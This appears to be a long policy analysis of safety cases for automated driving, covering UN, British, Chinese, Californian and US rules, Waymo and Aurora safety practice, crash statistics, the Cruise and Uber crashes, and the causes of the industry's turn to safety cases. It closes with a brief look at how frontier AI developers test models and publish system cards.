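On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, with similar technical content but different legal effects.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, which requires a government authority to approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. Other countries that apply the regulation accept that approval. The second instrument, a global technical regulation, falls under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. This regulation creates no approvals, and a country that votes for it must consider adopting it through its own lawmaking process but can decide not to.

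Both require four kinds of evidence. The first is a safety management system covering the product's whole life, which UN News says auditors must check. The developer also needs a safety case, and must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. After release, it must monitor the cars and report on their performance. Simulators and other test environments must meet credibility criteria, which addresses the doubts Song's interviewees had about their own simulators.

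The drafters chose to rely on these more than on strict pass/fail tests, as Japan's representative explained in meeting records collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). A fixed test would be easier to enforce, but a developer could tune its software to pass it, and a few track tests cover very little of what happens on a road. An audit can cover more, though its value depends on the auditors.

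GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that in January 2026 Switzerland's representative asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to countries that only receive approved vehicles. Britain's representative answered that they applied only to the authority granting the approval. This spares small countries from each hiring machine-learning specialists. But if one authority approves a weak safety case, cars of that type can enter other countries whose officials have never examined that safety case.

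The two instruments also take effect at different times. Countries can object to Regulation No. 185 until the end of January 2027, so it can't take effect before then, and no manufacturer can have an approval under it in December 2026. UN News had reported in June that the framework would enter into force in roughly a month. The technical regulation was final when the forum voted, but it applies in a country only once that country writes it into law.

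### Britain, China and Washington

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a Statement of Safety Principles, which officials will use to decide whether a car can drive itself safely enough. The statement is still a draft, but under the Act it must ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that road safety in Great Britain is better with them than without them.

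A fleet can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. In the earlier invented example, a robotaxi fleet injured 60 people where ordinary drivers would have injured 100, so the fleet improves road safety. If careful and competent drivers would have injured only 50 (nobody has the real figures), it still fails the other requirement. The Act is tougher than California's rules on one point that matters for safety cases, because it makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold relevant facts.

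China's mandatory standard is due to apply from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UN working group in January 2026 that the standard is based on the draft technical regulation but adds further and more detailed provisions. A manufacturer that prepares a safety case for the UN rules should therefore be able to reuse much of it in China, but not necessarily all.

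In the United States, federal proposals on safety cases have not yet been adopted. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP, in which independent assessors would examine how participants manage safety. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require developers to have a safety case. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. American officials also said they would invite public comments on the draft UN technical regulation, a first step towards using it.

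| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What the developer has to show | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Voluntary self-assessments; safety cases only proposed | Nothing about driving ability before release | NHTSA, mainly when it suspects a defect |
| California | Adopted 28 April 2026, with some parts phased in | No unreasonable risk, plus minimum test miles | The DMV, with outside experts if it chooses |
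| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted by the forum, but countries can still object | No unreasonable risk, and driving at least as good as a competent human's | The authority that grants the approval |
| UN global technical regulation | Final, but each country decides whether to adopt it | Much the same as No. 185 | Depends on the country |
| Britain | Act passed in 2024; safety principles in draft | Safety at least equal to careful and competent drivers | The government, before it authorises a vehicle |
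| China | Published 30 July 2026; applies from July 2027 | Requirements based on the draft UN technical regulation, with more detail | The national vehicle approval system |

### How much risk is unreasonable?

California's definition of a safety case depends on the term "unreasonable risk", which the state does not define, although it does define "imminent hazard". Developers can use the definition in ISO 26262 or propose their own limit, so two companies could get permits with very different limits.

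San Francisco's county transportation authority, SFCTA (2025), called the draft rules a "self-certification framework" and asked for clearly defined risk thresholds. It wanted the California DMV to calculate collisions, injuries and deaths per mile, as NHTSA does for ordinary traffic and Waymo does for its own cars. Members of the public suggested consequences after more than three accidents. The DMV replied that a fixed count was too rigid and that it preferred to evaluate the whole system.

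The DMV is right about the three accidents, because a large fleet would soon reach that number however well it drove. That objection doesn't apply to a rate per mile. A rate would be of little use for a company's first permit, since 50,000 miles are far too few to measure one. But for a fleet that drives millions of miles a year, the DMV could set a maximum injury rate now, and anyone with the data could check whether the fleet stays below it. The DMV would still need a separate rule for repeated defects like the missed school-bus signal.

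The UN forum has not yet decided whether injuries to animals count. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". The draft already required cars to deal with animal behaviour, but some experts asked whether the change would oblige cars to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a meeting in July, after the forum's vote on the regulations.

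## Have safety cases made automated driving safer?

There is now strong evidence that Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers do. Waymo also has a safety case, but that doesn't mean the safety case made the cars safer. A company could build an excellent car before writing its safety case, and even a mediocre car could have a well-written one.

### How Waymo and Aurora approve a release

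Waymo's October 2020 account of how it approves driverless operation divides its methods into three layers: hardware (including backup brakes and steering), driving behaviour, and operations such as remote assistance. Engineers evaluated driving behaviour by analysing hazards, testing specific scenarios and simulating large deployments, partly by replaying recorded drives. A Safety Board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams resolved safety issues and approved new activities. At the time, Waymo's cars had covered 20 million miles on public roads but only 74,000 without a human driver, so approving driverless operation depended heavily on judgement.

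By March 2023, Waymo was organising these methods into a safety case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) starts from the claim that Waymo's taxi service poses no unreasonable risk. It divides the hazards into those from the vehicle's architecture, its driving and the running of the service, and sets acceptance criteria for each. The driving criteria, for example, depend on how severe a crash could be and whether the Waymo car created the conflict or was responding to somebody else. Waymo then assesses whether the argument is sound, the evidence is reliable and staff followed the process in practice.

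Waymo hoped that publishing its approach would ease concerns about confirmation bias. It does so only partly, because the publication is, in the words of Favarò and colleagues, "a methods paper, not a results paper". Outsiders can see what kinds of claims Waymo makes, but they can't check the evidence or find out whether a software version has ever failed.

In 2025 Waymo published twelve criteria for approving later changes, such as safety-relevant software updates, new cities and new vehicles. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the criteria cover whether the system meets its requirements, performs well where it will operate, and has monitoring that can catch new risks. California's rules largely leave software updates to the developer. The criteria fill that gap, but Waymo decides whether it has met them.

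Waymo did let outsiders examine part of this process. In November 2025 it announced that TÜV SÜD, the certification company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. Waymo says the auditors read its policies for creating claims and choosing evidence, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. The auditors found that the safety case programme satisfied ISO 15026-2, a general standard for such arguments, and the guidance of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium.

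The audit covered how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case. Waymo's announcement includes no verdict on whether the cars are safe enough and no mention of UL 4600. An audit like this can catch a company that ignores its own procedures, but it can miss a false claim that the company accepted while following them.

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published more of its argument's structure. Its 2021 framework begins with the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support this one: the vehicle drives proficiently, responds safely to faults, is continuously improved, and can withstand misuse and attack, and the company is trustworthy. Engineers divide these into many smaller claims for a particular route. Aurora regularly told investors how much of the case for its first route, between Dallas and Houston, was complete.

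Aurora postponed its launch from the end of 2024 to April 2025, saying it needed more time for validation. It then declared the safety case complete and began driverless deliveries. A few weeks later, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, which cited prototype parts. Aurora said the observer wasn't necessary for safety. The delay suggests that an unfinished safety case can hold up a release, though an ordinary test plan might have done the same. Paccar's request shows that another company with a stake in the truck was not satisfied.

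### Crashes, injuries and insurance claims

Aurora's trucks have not driven enough for researchers to measure serious harm, so most of the evidence on outcomes concerns Waymo. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police records from the same areas. Of the eleven crash types they examined, collisions with other vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction, at 96%. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* also lists 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists, and 82% fewer with motorcyclists.

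Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Di Lillo and colleagues at Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re counted third-party claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives the totals as nine property damage claims and two injury claims. At the human rate there would have been about 75 and 25. The reductions were almost as large compared with human drivers of recent car models, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

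The best independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from an American research institute funded by car insurers. The researchers read the descriptions of 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA. During the study period, 2021 to 2024, companies had to report even tiny bumps, which human drivers rarely do, so the researchers judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported each incident to the police. Only 22% of the eligible incidents clearly or possibly met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such incidents over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

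Waymo's own running comparison with human drivers is now the largest, covering 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas through June 2026. Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. It had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58.

| Study | Driverless miles | What it counted | Waymo compared with human drivers |
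|---|---|---|---|
| Di Lillo and colleagues (Swiss Re and Waymo) | 25.3 million | Insurance claims for injuries | 92% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues (insurers' institute) | About 50 million | Crashes a reasonable person might report | 68% fewer |
| Kusano and colleagues (Waymo) | 56.7 million | Crashes with suspected serious injuries | 85% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer |

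These studies count many of the same miles, and all of them depend on Waymo's mileage figures. Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote three of them. But Waymo publishes its data for others to reanalyse, and it must report injury crashes to NHTSA. The institute chose its own method and still found a large reduction. The result would reverse only if Waymo were hiding a great many crashes.

### How much does the benchmark matter?

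The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its cars had similar injury crash rates in the two cities, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. Most of the difference between the two reductions comes from the human benchmark, which was 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

The institute's human injury-crash rate for San Francisco was 1.27. Waymo's benchmark is higher partly because it includes an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. It also gives more weight to the busy districts where Waymo's cars drive most, while the institute averaged the whole urban area. Waymo's weighting makes sense because taxis that work downtown should be compared with other cars there. With the institute's figures, the reduction in San Francisco is still large, at about 76%.

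Empty cars also lower the injury figures. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that the institute counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify crash reports from all operators. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had someone inside, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap, which reflects less harm per crash rather than better driving. But they can't explain the whole reduction in injuries, because Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

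Waymo also says it can't compare its crash rate with that of attentive, unimpaired drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It does use a model of such a driver in its testing. After one of its cars hit a child near a school in January 2026, causing minor injuries, Waymo said that, based on this model, an attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. That estimate depends on Waymo's simulation, so it is weaker evidence than the crash counts.

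All of these results combine many software versions, and Jang points out that each release can change the risk. Waymo's figures also cover only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison.

### What do the data say about deaths?

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths, so it doesn't publish a separate one. Its total is now close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths. A blog post from the law firm Reyes Law, *has waymo caused a fatal crash*, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026.

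In the first, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. Shaban reports that a passenger in another vehicle and a dog died, and that nobody blamed the Waymo. Such a crash provides little evidence about the software, but the benchmark for human drivers includes similar crashes, so leaving this one out would make the comparison unfair.

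The institute's data suggest that human drivers on comparable roads were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. The law firm's count of three is half that, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. The comparison is also rough, because the law firm's count runs two months longer than Waymo's mileage and covers more places. Waymo's cars may well prevent deaths, particularly as they have so few serious crashes, but the data on fatal crashes aren't yet enough to confirm it.

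### The crash that ended Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise had cars on San Francisco's streets at the same time as Waymo. In the crash of 2 October 2023, its robotaxi hit the woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then stopped. An engineering firm that Cruise hired later found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Its standard response to a side impact was to pull over, so the car set off again with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at around 7 mph, before stopping again. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably made her injuries worse.

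Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. California DMV officials met with the company that day but did not learn that the car had moved again. They later said they had seen only the part of the video up to the first stop. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had tried to play all of it, sometimes over a bad internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA and its statements to the press.

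On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November. A year later, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

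Cruise had described its safety process in public reports, but it never published a full safety case, and California did not require one in 2023. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Cruise had argued that pulling over after a collision was safe, or what evidence it had. A careful safety case might have included the claim that the car stays still until it knows where everyone is. But Cruise would have had to imagine a person trapped under the car, a situation its engineers evidently hadn't designed for.

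A somewhat similar crash happened in Dallas in August 2026. A human driver hit a man who was crossing the road and pushed him into a Waymo car going the other way. The man died. Police said the Waymo stopped, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. One crash with a different geometry is too little evidence to tell whether Waymo learned from Cruise's crash or its software had always behaved differently.

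Concealing that its car had dragged a pedestrian did Cruise at least as much damage as the dragging itself. A safety case wouldn't have prevented the concealment, because a regulator who relies on a company's safety case also relies on the company to report failures.

### School buses and freeways

Waymo's own problems after release give some idea of how early its process finds them. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car illegally passing a stopped school bus, according to The Robot Report. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. Austin's school district then reported 19 such cases since the start of the school year and asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children. In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to change their software.

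The recall did not end the problem. NTSB investigators are examining further cases in Austin, including one on 12 January 2026 and another two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. In the first, the car asked a remote assistant in Michigan about the school bus, the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. Human drivers also passed the bus, six vehicles did so in total, and there was no crash. TÜV SÜD had recently confirmed that Waymo's remote assistance programme followed the industry's best practice, but that finding did not rule out an error like this one.

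The freeway problems also came back after Waymo had tried to deal with them. On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and that one had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. The DMV called this "an imminent hazard to public safety", and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo has corrected the issues. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in California once that year because of safety problems. This time it stopped them nationwide. According to Fortune, Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

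By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two recalls on the same day, one without a fix ready, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

A recall alone is weak evidence of a bad process, because a company that never looks for defects would have nothing to recall. The order of events is more informative. Outsiders publicised the school-bus problem, and both it and the construction-zone problem continued after a first attempt to control them. Waymo may have known about the school-bus problem before the television station did, but its remedy came months later. In both cases the company or the DMV acted before the defect had caused a known injury, which is much better than Uber's record in Tempe. But a good monitoring process should have caught such a basic driving error earlier, especially near children.

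These incidents are compatible with the 82% reduction in injury crashes. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury count, and the comparison excludes the freeway incidents.

### Did the safety case make the difference?

There is no sign that Waymo's record was noticeably worse before it had a safety case, as it should have been if the safety case had caused the improvement. A 2017 study by the same insurers' institute found that the crash rate of Google's test cars was 64% lower than that of human drivers, close to the 68% in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because the early cars had safety drivers, and keeping the rate low without them was a major achievement. The safety case may have helped with that, but so may better sensors, larger training sets, more simulation and a cautious choice of streets. Waymo introduced these together, so we can't tell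 from its crash rate how much each contributed.

The other test is to compare Waymo with companies that have published little about their safety cases, but few companies publish the mileage this would require. Dallas Observer's *AI, take the wheel* reports 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin involving the self-driving cars behind Uber's new robotaxi service, but without the miles driven, we can't calculate a crash rate.

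Cruise and Waymo are easier to compare because both had to report their mileage to California regulators. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared their crashes in San Francisco over about a million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise, and found a higher crash rate for Cruise. But the comparison covers only two companies, and they differed in software, streets, hours and management as well as in how they argued for safety.

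Jang compares types of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. Driverless cars were rear-ended about eight times as often as they rear-ended another vehicle, while for human drivers the two were equally common. The ratio was similar when Jang left out Waymo, which suggests that other companies' cars also rarely run into the vehicle ahead. But the sample without Waymo was small, and the mix of crash types can't show which fleet crashes least.

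Even a clear difference in crash rates between companies would be hard to interpret. A company with good engineers, plenty of money and a cautious board is more likely both to build a safe car and to write a careful safety case and publish its method. Safety cases would then be associated with fewer crashes even if they prevented none.

The evidence therefore can't show that safety cases reduced Waymo's crashes, that a fleet is more dangerous because its developer hasn't published one, or that a safety case would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. It also doesn't show that safety cases are useless, since nobody knows how many bad releases Waymo's process has stopped.

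If companies disclosed which claims in their safety cases had failed before a release, and what they changed as a result, outsiders could begin to see whether writing the safety case had affected the car's safety. Records of those decisions would be better evidence than another comparison of crash rates. Aurora's postponed launch is one of the few public examples.

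## What drove the turn to safety cases?

Self-driving companies adopted safety cases before anyone could show that safety cases made the cars safer, so good results can't explain the change. Four explanations are plausible: crashes alarmed the companies, regulators demanded safety cases, insurers demanded them, or safety engineers promoted them through standards bodies.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
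| 2017 | Burton and co-authors sketch a safety case for a network that detects objects. |
| March 2018 | An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe. |
| April 2018 | The talks that lead to UL 4600 begin. |
| November 2018 | Uber says it is working on a safety case. |
| February 2019 | Britain asks companies to write safety cases for road trials. |
| July 2019 | Uber publishes its safety case framework. |
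| April 2020 | UL publishes UL 4600. |
| 2021 | Aurora publishes its framework. |
| March 2023 | Waymo publishes its approach to safety cases. |
| April 2026 | California adopts rules that require a safety case. |

### What Uber did after the crash

If crashes were the main cause of the turn to safety cases, we would expect developers to have shown little interest in them before the crashes, crash investigators to have called for them, and companies without a serious crash to have been slower to adopt them.

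Uber stopped its road tests the day after the Tempe crash, reviewed its own procedures and commissioned an outside review led by the law firm LeClairRyan and Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman. The reviewers recommended a safety management system (SMS), stronger leadership on safety, more training and better procedures, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018). They also told Uber to learn from aviation, nuclear energy and shipping (The Global Legal Post, *Lawyers report on Uber self-driving safety issues*). They warned that a company's safety culture has to grow gradually through practical measures and shared learning, and that one "near-death experience" is not enough to create it. Laris (2018), in *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian*, traces this warning to the human-error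 researcher James Reason.

Uber had made many changes by the time it resumed testing on 20 December 2018. The NTSB describes the main ones:

- **People:** Uber put a second operator back in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.
- **Software:** Uber removed the one-second delay before emergency braking. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's own emergency braking could stay on.
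- **Organisation:** A new safety department, independent of the development and testing teams, took over operator training. Any employee could ask for testing to stop.

At first the cars drove only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Uber expected the SMS to take four or five years to complete.

None of these changes is a safety case, and a company can have an SMS without one. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish its SMS and that NHTSA require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which NHTSA would then evaluate, but it did not ask for a safety case.

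In November 2018 Uber said it was working on a safety case, which was more than its critics had asked for. Koopman (2018), in *Uber ATG Safety Report*, found nothing that looked like a formal safety case in the documents Uber released. Kenner (2019), Uber's director of product safety engineering, wrote in slides that the case would show that the vehicles met five principles by being proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy.

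On 16 July 2019, Uber published its safety case framework. It starts from the claim that Uber's vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads" and works down to what the company would have to show about hardware, software, testing and staff training. The framework was closer to an outline than a full safety case, because it set out the claims without the evidence that a particular car met them, though Quartz called it the industry's first safety case. Uber invited other companies to borrow and modify it. "We have to earn back the trust," said Noah Zych, a senior manager in the self-driving unit. A year later, Uber had an independent safety advisory board, according to Claims Journal (2020).

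The crash gave Uber a reason to publish, but some of the groundwork came earlier. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that Uber already had a technical system safety team, but nobody in charge of operational safety. Uber had also asked RAND in 2017 for a framework to measure the safety of automated cars. The request shows that people at Uber were already looking for better evidence than test miles, although the framework was not a safety case.

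The crash explanation fits other companies less well. Waymo had not had a fatal crash when it published its safety framework in 2020, though Uber's crash may have worried the whole industry. Tesla had a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016 while its Autopilot driver assistance was steering. The NTSB blamed the crash partly on the driver's overreliance on automation and asked six manufacturers to monitor drivers better, but Tesla did not respond by publishing a safety case. The Cruise crash happened after Uber, Aurora and Waymo had published their frameworks, so it could not have started the change.

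### Did the law come first?

If regulators were the main cause, legal duties should have come before industry practice. In the United States they came afterwards.

Uber's return to the road is the clearest test of whether regulators drove the turn to safety cases, because Uber needed Pennsylvania's cooperation to resume testing in Pittsburgh. According to AASHTO Journal's *Uber Issues Safety Report in Hopes of Restarting Driverless Vehicle Testing*, Uber's 70-page report of November 2018 was meant to help win approval. But in its guidance, Pennsylvania mostly asked applicants to confirm a list of statements, such as that they had tested the car under controlled conditions and trained its safety drivers. Uber resumed testing almost seven months before it published its safety case framework, so the framework wasn't a condition of returning to the road.

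In California, industry practice shaped the law. The state required a safety case almost seven years after Uber published its framework, and it took the safety case's 14 elements from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. Uber had joined the group partly to "build upon the Safety Case Framework with our peers", as its head of safety, Nat Beuse, said in the AVSC announcement.

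Britain is the main exception. In February 2019 the government revised its 2015 code of practice for road trials, asking companies to write a safety case before a trial and to publish a shortened version. The code was not legally binding, but it came five months before Uber's framework and more than a year before UL 4600. Britain had long used safety cases in other industries, and its transport department supported Bloomfield and colleagues' work on applying them to automated vehicles.

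It is hard to show that the British code influenced American companies. Uber compared some of its material to a typical airline manual, and the American developers were mostly testing in the United States. Britain's example does show that a government can ask for safety cases early if it already has people who know how to use them.

Regulators could also have influenced companies through rules they had not yet written, because a company that expects regulation has good reason to propose a form it can accept. Beuse, a former NHTSA official, said the framework would let the industry keep certifying itself, "but we're not relying on the government to give a stamp of approval". Uber also favoured self-certification in a submission to Australia's National Transport Commission, with companies certifying against general safety principles while more specific standards were being developed.

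At the federal level, however, the threat was weak. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that NHTSA did not seem to intend to develop standards for automated driving. By then only 16 developers had submitted a voluntary self-assessment, while 62 had permits to test in California. NHTSA (2020) replied to the NTSB's recommendations the following March, but the self-assessments remained voluntary.

### What did insurers do?

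If insurers had driven the change, some would probably have made cover or lower premiums depend on a safety case. Insurers have supported safety testing before. According to UL Standards & Engagement, associations of insurers helped fund the testing laboratory that became UL in the 1890s, when electricity was a new fire risk.

Insurers helped write UL 4600, but The Robot Report notes that the standard leaves out insurance liability. California's financial-responsibility rule gave them little more influence. Since 2014, companies testing automated cars there have had to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, but a bond or self-insurance is enough. A rich company therefore doesn't have to convince an insurer that its cars are safe.

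The insurance industry's most visible contribution has been research on crashes and claims, such as Swiss Re's work with Waymo. This research measures what happened once the cars were on the road. It can be done without a safety case, and it came too late to explain why companies began writing them.

Insurers can also set prices without a safety case. Jang built a model to help them do this when a robotaxi company enters a new city. It uses crash records from other cities, road types, weather, hours of operation and the software version, but not the quality of the company's safety case.

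But Jang's results also suggest why an insurer might want a safety case. Even with 116 million miles of Waymo driving in four cities, the model gave each city's own record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, where 1 would mean relying on that record alone. The rest of the estimate had to come from other information, and a good safety case could supply some of it. There is little public evidence that insurers have used safety cases this way or pressed companies to write them, but insurance contracts are private, so some insurers may have asked for one without outsiders knowing.

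### The engineers behind UL 4600

The history is what we would expect if engineers and standards bodies were the main cause. People were arguing for the method before the crash, and it came from industries that already used it. It also spread to companies whether or not they had had a crash, although this spread is harder to interpret than it looks.

Koopman and Wagner had explained in 2016 why the usual methods fell short, and Burton and his co-authors outlined their safety case in 2017. UL then developed its standard with Edge Case Research, Wagner's company, which Koopman had co-founded. Edge Case Research sells safety and testing services, so it stood to gain from a demanding standard. Koopman also had a vote on the panel, as he says in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*.

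UL lists experts from outside the car industry on the panel, in aviation, rail, process control and military systems. European railway standards already required a safety case for electronic signalling, and the British military had used safety cases for years, with mixed results for the Nimrod aircraft. UL 4600 also lets developers reuse work done under MIL-STD-882, the American military's system safety standard, and IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety.

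Deb Prince, who chaired the panel, said in the Center for Auto Safety's podcast episode *UL 4600* that more than 200 people besides the voting members followed the work or commented on it. She said the participants included the parts supplier Bosch, Pennsylvania's transport department and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. The regulators were helping to write a voluntary standard.

Prince also said the panel chose a safety case because companies were using such different technology, in such different conditions, that a committee trying to write fixed requirements might have had nothing to publish after five years. With a safety case approach, UL published its standard within two years of the first talks. Lieu (2021) gave a similar reason for Aurora's choice, writing that "no single test, industry standard, or best practice" could cover all of an automated vehicle's safety.

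Aurora is not an independent example of a company adopting the method without a crash of its own. It bought Uber's self-driving unit in January 2021, and the five main claims in its framework match Uber's five principles. The method probably spread partly because Uber's people and documents moved to Aurora.

Uber publicly supported UL 4600. In the Underwriters Laboratories (2020) press release, Beuse praised an approach that "allows for rapid iteration and feedback". Waymo did not sit on the panel, according to Prince, and developed its own approach, so UL 4600 alone can't explain why Waymo adopted safety cases. Public opposition from companies is hard to find, perhaps because the standard was voluntary.

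Some safety engineers complained that Uber had borrowed too little from their field. Martyn (2019), in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, asked why Uber had not started by adapting the processes used by Airbus, Siemens or Boeing. Bloomfield and colleagues also found that some newcomers to the field were unfamiliar with classical safety engineering. Neither point is evidence that software companies would have arrived at safety cases on their own.

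This explanation does not account for the timing. Engineers in other industries had used safety cases for decades, and their arguments about self-driving cars were public by 2017. The large American developers did not publish frameworks until after the Tempe crash, so something else must have made them receptive.

### Trust and the empty driver's seat

Companies most often cite public trust as the reason for this shift. Waymo published its first framework in October 2020, and its *Sharing our safety framework* (2020) says transparency and accountability are important for showing that its operations are trustworthy. Trust can explain why a company publishes a framework, but it is a weaker reason to do the expensive internal work, most of which the public never sees.

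Liability may have mattered as well, because a company that removes the driver becomes the obvious target of a lawsuit after a crash. A safety case could help the company show that it took reasonable care, but it could also give the injured person's lawyers a list of the risks the company knew about. The companies say little about this in public, as one would expect whether or not liability influenced them.

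Developers probably turned to safety cases because they needed to justify removing the driver. While a safety driver is watching the road, a company can argue that the driver will catch the software's mistakes. Koopman wrote in 2018 that Uber still relied mainly on its operators for safety and would need "a much stronger story" before removing them. UL 4600 covers only vehicles that drive without human supervision. Favarò and colleagues define a safety case as a formal explanation of how a company decides that its system is safe enough to deploy without a human driver.

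The timing also supports the idea that companies turned to safety cases because they were removing the human driver. Waymo published its 2020 framework in the same month that it opened its driverless service to the general public, and Aurora declared its safety case complete just before it began driverless deliveries. This also helps explain why Tesla responded differently to the 2016 crash, since Autopilot still relied on a driver. Uber fits less well, because it published its framework while it still had two people in every test car. It was in no position to remove them, but it badly needed to regain trust.

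Commercial customers can also ask for evidence. Uber no longer develops its own self-driving cars, but Uber (2025) sets safety guidelines for the companies that supply them. These guidelines date from 2022, so they could help keep the practice going but did not start it.

### Which explanation is strongest?

The engineers and standards bodies probably mattered most, because their work best explains why companies chose safety cases over other remedies. The reviews after Tempe led to a safety management system, more supervision and better software, and Uber could have stopped there without writing a safety case. The engineers' method also suited companies that wanted to remove the driver and had no accepted test to pass.

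Crashes were a close second in importance. The Tempe crash best explains why the change began in 2018 and why Uber published its framework. Without it, something like UL 4600 would probably still have appeared, but perhaps several years later and with less support from the companies.

Regulators come third among the drivers of this shift. In the United States they mostly followed the industry, although British regulators moved earlier. Companies may also have adopted safety cases partly to head off stricter rules. Regulators will matter more from now on because companies must comply with permit conditions, whereas they can abandon voluntary frameworks.

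Insurers come last. That is the safest part of the ranking, unless private contracts turn out to contain demands that nobody has published.

The order of the first two is much less certain. The talks about UL 4600 began five weeks after the crash, so their effects are hard to separate. Uber's internal records from 2017 could help settle the order. If its system safety team was already planning a safety case, that would support putting the engineers first. If managers had rejected the idea and changed their minds only after Tempe, the crash should probably come first.

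## How far have frontier AI developers followed the same path?

Frontier AI developers have been discussing safety cases since 2024, and a few of their published documents now resemble one. Most of the evidence still comes from testing a finished model. Developers usually report these tests in a system card, which they publish with each new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people with biology, and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

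### What do the tests support?

Passing a capability test shows that a model can do the task, but a model that fails might only have lacked good instructions or enough tools. A developer who argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous therefore also has to argue that the test brought out its full ability.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others had Claude with its safeguards removed. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% scored by those without it. Anthropic's threshold for stronger protections was 2.8 times, or a score of 70%. Because the trial's margin of error was 13 points, Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it applied the stronger protections.

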